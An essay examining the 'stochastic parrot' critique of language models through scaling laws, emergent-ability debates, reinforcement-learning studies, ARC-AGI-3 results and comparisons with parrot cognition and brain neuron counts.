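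OpenAI says that most of the October results followed one fixed procedure, without special help for each problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including one on the Riemann zeta function, where people edited the write-up. The company hasn't published the prompts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because those questions seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of.

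### Whether remixing was always part of the phrase

Defenders of the phrase can reply that none of this counts against it, because "stochastic", as Bender uses the word, always allowed for new output. They are right about new strings, so a critic who points to an original sonnet hasn't refuted anything Bender and her co-authors wrote.

Whether language models only remix their training text when they show skills or write proofs depends on what "remixing" means. If it means rearranging phrases according to how often they occur together, the exact translations and the August proofs count against the claim that models only remix. If it means producing any output from familiar parts, every proof ever written is a remix, since a proof applies known rules to known definitions or to new ones built from them. No proof could then count against the label, but the label would no longer help anyone predict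 what a model will fail to do.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept the "stochastic parrot" label for models with pretraining alone but reject it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them and learn from what they have written. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because a model with pretraining alone can also use its own earlier text. Still, the strongest results here come from systems with a good deal of post-training, so it would be a mistake to credit next-token prediction for all of these results.

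Bender (2024) writes, "What's not in the training data can't be 'learned' by the model." In context, the sentence repeats her argument about form and meaning, though it sounds like a prediction about novelty. A new theorem contradicts a popular reading of it, that a model can never get further than the people who wrote its training text, but leaves her argument intact. Anyone who used "parrot" to forecast that these systems would never solve an open problem was wrong, though they can still doubt that Astra understands what an Erdős problem is about.

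## Whether scaling can produce qualitatively new capabilities

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or computation while keeping the basic method the same. Some critics grant that scaling has improved language models but say it can only produce a more fluent parrot. Their opponents point out that GPT-3 could do sums that GPT-2, a much smaller model of nearly the same design, could not. Whether that is a new kind of capability depends on what "qualitatively new" means.

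A "qualitatively new" capability could mean a jump in test scores, where small models do no better than guessing but models above a certain size score much higher. It could also mean that a larger model has a mechanism that smaller ones lack, such as a procedure for carrying digits instead of a table of remembered sums, or that a task no system could do has become routine. These changes can happen separately, since a score can jump without a new mechanism and a task can become routine gradually over many years.

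### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers can predict the loss of a large model quite accurately before anyone trains it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the cross-entropy loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the training runs.

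The original constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data by reading the colours of the dots in one of the original graphs. They found that the published formula fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The published error margins were also so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.35, B = 2,085 and b = 0.37.

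We can use these values to compare two models that took about the same amount of computation to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 2.00. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their theory, had 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 1.97 if the terms are added before rounding. Giving Chinchilla ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about a hundred times the computation and reduce its loss only to 1.89.

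So the loss falls smoothly, with diminishing returns, and the formula has no threshold size at which it changes abruptly. But the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are fairly easy. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 where a smaller one gave it 0.1. This reduces the average loss by (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. That is too small to notice on a graph of the loss, even though the larger model usually gets right a calculation that the smaller one usually got wrong.

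Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model can also lower its loss by learning more facts, such as football results. The formula therefore doesn't predict which abilities a larger model will have, and the minimum loss, E, doesn't imply a limit on ability.

### Emergent abilities

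*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases where small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, a well-known example, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

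Some techniques also worked only with models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem, known as chain-of-thought prompting, didn't beat ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was its left-to-right design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the earlier models had failed because they were too small, not because of their method.

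Wei and colleagues cautioned that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. They also found that, on six of their tasks, models gave the right answers more probability as they grew, even before their scores improved.

Many of these tests put a few solved examples in the prompt. Sheng Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and skill at using such examples. That may explain many of the jumps, but picking up a new task from a few examples is itself a useful ability, and small models are bad at it.

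### How a harsh score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has n tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, then

chance of a correct answer ≈ (accuracy per token)ⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

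| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If three models of increasing size had these accuracies, a graph of the last column would show an ability appearing from almost nothing, even though accuracy per token rose gradually. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true, since a mistake in carrying a digit can also make the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and used the formula as an approximation.

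They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth curve. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Earlier tests had included too few questions to detect such rare successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of those claims depended on two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives each option. They also created apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score. Schaeffer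 told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that the whole is "greater than the sum of its parts".

The new usefulness is still real. A payment won't arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run at all. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and going from 3% to 90% turns something useless into something worth using. The metric argument does undermine the claim that such changes can't be foreseen, because anyone who had tracked per-token accuracy could have predicted this one. It also suggests how steady progress could keep making new tasks practical. At a per-token accuracy of 0.99, a model would get a 100-token answer completely right only 37% of the time, and at 0.999 it would do so 90% of the time.

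### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether a jump still appears when the metric, the selection of questions or the prompt changes, and then looking for a mechanism behind it. Some jumps have passed at least part of this test.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so loss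 predicted ability better than size did.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they measured the probability of the right option instead of counting right answers, which is a good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. The maths problems are weaker evidence because they scored only exact answers on those. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97.

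Chance can also affect whether a model of a given size gains a capability. Most graphs of scaling show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned a general method and one of networks that had not.

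As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success, though the chance of success has only doubled. Someone who trained one network of each size might see a sudden jump, a gradual rise or a decline, depending on luck.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the loss, so the choice of metric did not create them. They also found a true minimum size, because single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they performed perfectly on the lengths they were trained on. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

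To test a real language model, they erased part of the final layers of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, then retrained it from 80 random starting points on news text with some exam questions mixed in. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, only some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice form. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 did. Some of the jumps in exam scores may therefore come from learning the multiple-choice format rather than the subject. This can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since their models improved steadily on another test with a similar multiple-choice format.

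### New mechanisms inside the network

In the clock-arithmetic experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the network went from memorising sums to calculating them, which is a clear case of a new mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small language models, and presents this as a sign of internal reorganisation. But these changes happened during training, and a mechanism that forms suddenly in one network needn't appear suddenly as networks get larger.

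*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, and concludes that emergent abilities aren't a mirage. The conclusion seems right for that task. It's unclear how many useful abilities have such a minimum, because a model that writes out intermediate steps runs through its layers again with every token, and so needs fewer layers for the same reasoning.

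Krakauer and colleagues think the standard for emergence is too low in most discussions. An engineer can predict how water will flow from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking molecules. In physics and biology, emergence means that such a short description has become possible, and it doesn't require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a language model's ability should count as emergent only if the model has formed a new internal representation that leaves out irrelevant detail and uses that representation to perform the task.

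They don't count a jump in the score as emergence on its own. A program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence. They accept Othello-GPT's internal board as a possible example but say there is only weak evidence that it drives the network's predictions. That judgment is rather harsh, since changing one disc on the internal board changed which moves the network predicted.

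Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it can't use its method for one kind of problem to develop a method for another. A good mathematician explains many things with a few ideas, which they sum up as "less is more". They note that a person can learn from a sentence of instruction what a monkey learns only through long training, and say that no language model has been shown to learn this way. In experiments by Zimmerman and colleagues, the models that followed written rules for invented languages seem to come fairly close, though only for the length of a conversation.

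Krakauer and colleagues include low energy use in their definition of intelligence. A system that solved every problem a mathematician can solve, but used a thousand times the energy, would not meet their definition. This is reasonable as a point about efficiency, but it leaves open how much scaling can achieve. They admit that nobody has a theory of which tasks larger models will be able to do without a change in internal structure.

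### The claim that scaling has a ceiling

Some critics accept that scaling has brought new abilities but still expect it to fall short of human-level cognition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models won't reach that level at any size. He argues that text contains only a little of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the physical world.

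LeCun has also argued that a system that writes one token at a time will eventually go wrong, because each token carries some risk of error and the risks compound. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same calculation for shorter texts. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.004%. But accuracy per token rises as models improve, and models can also correct many errors later in their working. A system that could never recover from an error would be very unlikely to produce the computer-checked proofs of August 2026.

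LeCun's argument about sensory data is stronger. If it's right, language models should have the most trouble with physical tasks, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen, so their success in mathematics isn't much evidence against it. The argument has also become hard to test, because many leading models now learn from pictures as well as text. If such a model did well in the kitchen, he could fairly say that text alone hadn't been enough.

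Gary Marcus expects pure language models to remain unreliable on unfamiliar problems however large they get, and he thinks they need to be combined with systems that apply explicit rules to symbols. He counts tools that run computer code as such systems, so he takes the gains they bring as support for his view. It is fair to credit the tools for those gains, so the success of a product that uses them doesn't refute him.

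The scaling law supports both men in one respect, because each further reduction in the loss takes a larger increase in scale than the last. But a smaller gain in accuracy can make a bigger practical difference. In the ten-token example, raising per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the success rate by 32 percentage points, while the smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 increased it by 55.

Scaling is sometimes what a model needs to gain a new capability, but not always. PaLM's success at Word in Context is a reason not to treat today's failures as permanent. But Liu and colleagues got a network trained on planetary orbits to represent the force of gravity mainly by changing its input rather than by making it larger. A claim about a limit is most useful when it specifies the task and the method that will fail, so that others can test it.

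### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Newer models also differ from older ones in ways that don't involve scaling in the sense used here. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, which uses more computation on each question without changing the model's parameters. Many systems can search the web or run code. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

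If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, some of the recent progress comes from something other than pretraining at scale. If it only brings out what the pretrained model could already do, more of that progress is due to pretraining. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this debate "fundamental and unresolved".

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the second view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then

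pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on one of them to 60% and reduces its chance on the other to zero. Its average scores are then:

| | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is much more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share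 of problems solved in 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did enable the base model to solve more problems. They limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training or more interaction with an environment might give different results.

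Later work found something similar inside models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts each. Much of the early gain came from formatting answers correctly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changed the probabilities of different outputs but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

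In a more theoretical version of the argument, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes in its review, reinforcement learning can never produce an answer to which the base model gave zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every possible text, some probability. In practice, training can reward only the answers that the model happens to try. But as training changes the probabilities, the model can start to try answers that were once too improbable to come up. The same review cites ProRL, a study in which prolonged training kept extending what a model could solve in some difficult areas but stalled in others.

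The argument that reinforcement learning builds new abilities is mostly that it combines old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps creates complex chains of reasoning that the base model didn't have. The formula for ten-token answers shows how this could work. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and would probably fail even with 128 attempts. Training that raises each step to 90% brings the success rate to 35%, so a practically impossible problem becomes fairly manageable, even though every step was already within the model's ability.

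Several experiments support this. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could then handle more numbers than it had practised with and find solutions with structures it hadn't seen, although one kind of lopsided structure remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters then reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%.

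Finding a new approach is harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised one model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons from 13% to over 80%. When problems required a strategy that the training hadn't covered, accuracy mostly stayed close to zero.

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging across problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, so the total hid the gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that learning hard problems can extend a model's abilities but makes it forget easier ones.

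The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on how difficult the problems are. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled everything the models saw. Reinforcement learning produced real gains when the problems were slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, and none when they were too familiar or much too hard.

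On this evidence, short runs of reinforcement learning in small models mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and longer training on well-chosen problems can add new ones. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading companies train for longer by methods they don't publish, so their results may differ.

It is also odd to say that a model already "has" an ability it shows once in a hundred attempts, because people can use that ability only if they can tell which attempt is right. Sometimes a program can check, as with computer code that has good tests, and then anyone willing to pay for the attempts can use the ability. Otherwise the model is no use for the task, and training that makes it succeed most of the time changes what people can do with it.

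### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how quickly scores can change and how difficult it is to say why. It is a set of simple, unfamiliar game-like environments in which a player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the foundation designed it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and people can solve all the environments. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the system solved 60% of the environments.

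*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described its test, released in March 2026, as the only general test of its kind that AI systems hadn't mastered, as far as its developers knew. The best score by a leading model that spring was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between the game and the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Only the Standard score is comparable with the earlier scores. Both results came out on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the harness and not from further training.

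Within six months, systems built on language models disproved any prediction made in March that they would be unable to explore an unfamiliar environment. But scaling may not have caused the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. The models came from different companies and probably differed in size, training data, reinforcement learning and computation per move. Developers had also known the test's format since March. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable to overfitting as training data came to target them.

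To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same kind of data, give them the same post-training, and test them with the same harness and the same limit on computation per move. The developer would also need more than one run at each size, given what Zhao and colleagues found about luck. At the size of today's leading models, this would be extremely expensive.

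## What evolution's record with parrots and humans shows

Experiments that isolate the effect of scale cost so much that some people argue from evolution instead. Their argument seems to have no standard published version, but a fair reconstruction is:

1. Evolution has worked on parrots for tens of millions of years.
2. No parrot has reached human-level cognition, meaning reasoning and language about as general as a human adult's.
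3. Improving a language model is like working on a parrot.
4. So a language model won't reach human-level cognition either, however much anyone improves it.

The claims about parrots are true. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the split between macaws and grey parrots at about 30 million years ago, so parrots as a group are at least that old. But the conclusion follows only if evolution was pushing parrots towards human-level cognition, and if whatever stopped them would also stop a language model.

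### What Alex could do

In the late 1970s, Irene Pepperberg proposed to study whether grey parrots could use English words as symbols. One reviewer asked what she had been smoking, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022). *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Pepperberg, 2020) reviews what her best-known parrot, Alex, later did. When shown a mixture of blue and red keys and trucks and asked "How many blue key?", he gave the right number more than 80% of the time. Young children sometimes fail this task by giving the total.

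In another task, Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. He could do this even with objects whose particular colours and shapes he couldn't name, according to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*. An animal can pass simpler tests of sameness by noticing how varied a display looks, but that wouldn't help it choose among the three words.

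Alex could also add. A trainer hid objects under two cups, lifted each cup briefly and asked for the total, which was never more than six. He answered correctly about 90% of the time. When he saw each set for only two or three seconds, he always called five plus nothing "six", but with 10 to 15 seconds he got it right every time. Pepperberg thinks he needed the extra time to count. He had learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common, and he began to use it for a missing set without training. His grasp of zero was incomplete, though. When both cups were empty, he mostly refused to answer, and on three of eight trials he said "one".

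Pepperberg and a colleague spent almost a year teaching him to name the numerals 7 and 8, then taught him that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8. They never paired the new words with seven or eight objects during this training. When they later showed him sets of those sizes, he labelled them correctly on the first trials. This was his most impressive result, an inference that children make from about the age of four and that no ape had made.

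These results come from one bird with decades of intensive training, and Pepperberg herself doubts that any other species will ever acquire the whole of human language. Other tests of parrots give mixed results. Another of her grey parrots, Griffin, sometimes waited up to 15 minutes for a larger helping of nuts, but in a different test of patience, grey parrots waited only two or three seconds. No parrot has reached human-level cognition, but parrots can do more than repeat what they hear.

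In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares critics of language models to the scientists who for decades dismissed evidence of animal cognition, and asks that animals and language models be judged by the same standards. That's fair, but the same standard can give different results different weight. Alex's trainers knew that nobody had taught him the answer for a set of seven objects, while the developers of a language model often can't rule out that the test was in its training text.

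### A walnut-sized brain with a monkey's neurons

Parrots do all this with very small brains. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues offered a partial explanation in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They ground brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei, and counted them in small samples. Parrot and songbird brains contained about twice as many neurons, on average, as primate brains of the same mass. Large parrots also had at least as many neurons in the forebrain, the part most associated with planning and finding patterns, as some primates with much bigger brains. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, though the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

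The table gives counts for whole brains. The figures for the lizard, the crocodile and the goldcrest come from *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022). The parrot and monkey figures come from AI Impacts, and the human figure comes from *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain |
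|---|---|
| Asian water monitor, a lizard weighing 3.9 kg | 78 million |
| Nile crocodile weighing 90 kg | 83 million |
| Goldcrest, a songbird weighing 4.5 g | 164 million |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author on the 2016 study, acknowledges that nobody has firmly established how neuron counts relate to intelligence. AI Impacts made a rough comparison of the two parrots and two monkeys in the table by giving 83 people descriptions of the animals' behavior in the wild, without naming the species. On the whole, people rated the macaw and the squirrel monkey as more intelligent than the other two animals, which have half as many neurons, mainly because the macaw and squirrel monkey use tools. They didn't rate either the monkeys or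 the birds higher as a group. Laypeople's impressions of four animals are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that a primate's brain has a large advantage over a parrot's with the same number of neurons.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, whereas a macaw's forebrain has roughly 2 billion. No parrot has ever had close to 16 billion, so the record can't show what such a bird could do. Similarly, a developer who had trained only small models would have no results from the large model that the argument is about.

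### What selection favours

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't, so it is misleading to say that evolution "worked on" parrots. Suppose a mutation gives a parrot a larger brain that helps it find 2% more food but burns 3% more energy. The mutation will tend to die out, even if a longer series of such changes would eventually have produced a highly intelligent parrot.

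*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists several other reasons why selection may not favour intelligence. A more capable brain may take longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much selection also has nothing to do with intelligence. For example, immune systems and parasites continually evolve in response to each other.

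A brain's energy use rises with its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A mammal with three times as many neurons therefore needs about three times as much energy for its brain. Kverková and colleagues add that neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, so an animal can't reduce its energy use much by thinking less. Birds may need less energy per neuron. Rössler and Auersperg cite a finding that a pigeon's neurons use only a third as much glucose as a mammal's.

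Weight is a harder limit for an animal that flies. The heaviest parrot brain in the 2016 study weighed 20.73 grams and the highest neuron count was 3.14 billion, according to MRCVSonline's *Parrot and songbird brains 'contain more neurons than primates'*. At that density, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh

20.73 g × 86 ÷ 3.14 ≈ 570 g

and a large macaw weighs only about a kilogram. Matching just the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take a brain of about 170 grams, still a sixth of the bird's weight. Both figures are probably too low, because neurons become less densely packed as brains get larger. The bird could grow a bigger body to carry the brain, but then it would have more to lift.

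*Bird brains* suggests that the demands of flight produced these light, densely packed brains. Vanderbilt University treats that as an open question, since small neurons may be the older design. Flight also can't fully explain why parrots didn't become more intelligent, because the kākāpō of New Zealand, a heavy parrot that can't fly, hasn't evolved exceptional intelligence. Presumably a kākāpō with a much larger brain would have had to find more food without producing more chicks.

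Natural selection had no goal of producing human-level cognition, so the history of parrots isn't a failed attempt to produce it. Pretraining a language model doesn't have that goal either, but experiments on networks like Othello-GPT are a far better guide to what pretraining produces than the history of birds.

### Ancestors less able than a parrot

The human lineage is a counterexample to the argument's general pattern. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of reptiles and 37 of birds, combined the results with earlier counts, and reconstructed how neuron numbers evolved. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many brain neurons as reptiles of the same body size, and the two groups gained them separately. The study found only four major increases. Two occurred in the ancestry of parrots, at the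 origins of birds and of a group of land birds that includes parrots. The other two occurred in the ancestry of humans, at the origins of mammals and of primates.

Extinct animals can't be given Alex's number tests, but if the shared ancestor of parrots and humans had a brain like a living reptile's, it had far fewer neurons than a grey parrot. A grey parrot has about 20 times as many neurons as a water monitor that weighs several times more. The first mammals, and probably the early primates too, were presumably less able than a grey parrot at most of what Alex did, yet humans descended from them.

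The same argument would have led to a false conclusion if someone had made it about primates 30 million years ago. Primates had already been evolving for tens of millions of years, and none had reached human-level cognition. Those premises were as true of primates then as they are of parrots now, yet some of those primates' descendants were humans.

A defender of the parrot comparison can answer that human ancestors reached human-level cognition by becoming a different kind of animal, whereas a parrot is still a parrot. The argument then depends on what "parrot" means. If the word covers only animals with roughly a parrot's brain and way of life, no parrot will ever have human-level cognition, because a bird that did would no longer count as one. By the same reasoning, a language model that gained new mechanisms in training would no longer count as a stochastic parrot. If "parrot" means a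 starting point, the human lineage shows that limited starting points can lead to human-level cognition, but not that they usually do, since almost no other lineage on Earth has reached it.

### Whether humans are scaled-up primates

Human evolution bears on what scaling could do. Charles Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". If he was right, and the difference is mostly due to brain size, then an increase in size has at least once led to abilities that look completely new.

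Herculano-Houzel argued from anatomy in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, it is only about 11 times as heavy. A brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms if it scaled like a rodent's, but should weigh roughly what a human brain does if it scaled like a primate's. The human brain therefore has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But two brains can have the same number of neurons and be wired differently, so the count alone can't show that nothing else changed.

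In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, who co-wrote the conceptual-role defence of language models, extended the idea from anatomy to thought. They argue that evolution increased the general capacity of systems humans share with other animals, such as memory, attention and learning, rather than adding a special faculty for grammar, logic or understanding other minds. In their view, this difference of degree produced what look like differences of kind.

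An analogy such as "a key is to a lock as a password is to an account" shows how that could happen. To judge it, you have to keep four things in mind, work out how each pair is related, and compare the two relations. An animal that can hold only two or three will fail every time, even if it compares things the way a person does. With a little more memory, the same process would succeed, and an observer who saw only the test scores might conclude that a new faculty had appeared.

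A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the few million years since humans and chimpanzees separated were too short for a new kind of thinking to evolve, and that the brain region most involved in deliberate reasoning contains ordinary neurons. This is a good argument against completely new machinery in the brain, but a weaker one against changes in how the existing parts develop and connect, because a few genetic changes can affect the growth of a whole brain.

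Neuron counts also fit the scaling account less well outside the primates. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Humans have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but one study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion there, more than twice the human figure. The study used a different counting method, so the comparison is uncertain. If it holds, having more neurons in the cortex isn't enough for human-level cognition.

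Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that animals can recognise relations they perceive, such as two objects having the same colour. But they think only humans can reinterpret such relations as instances of more abstract ones and reason about the roles things play in them, as the analogy of the key and the password requires. They find this gap across many kinds of thinking, from causal reasoning to understanding other minds, and conclude that some change in how the brain represents the world must explain it.

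Alex's results don't refute them. Saying that two objects share a colour is a simpler task than comparing one relation with another. Alex's ability to infer the size of "seven" from its place in a sequence is harder for them to explain, though they could say that he learned a rule about number words. Pepperberg also cites a study in which monkeys and children aged three to five learned that one symbol meant "match the colour" and another "match the shape". Only the children could apply these rules to new colours and shapes. That fits a difference in kind, but it also fits Pepperberg's explanation that the children had far more experience with symbols.

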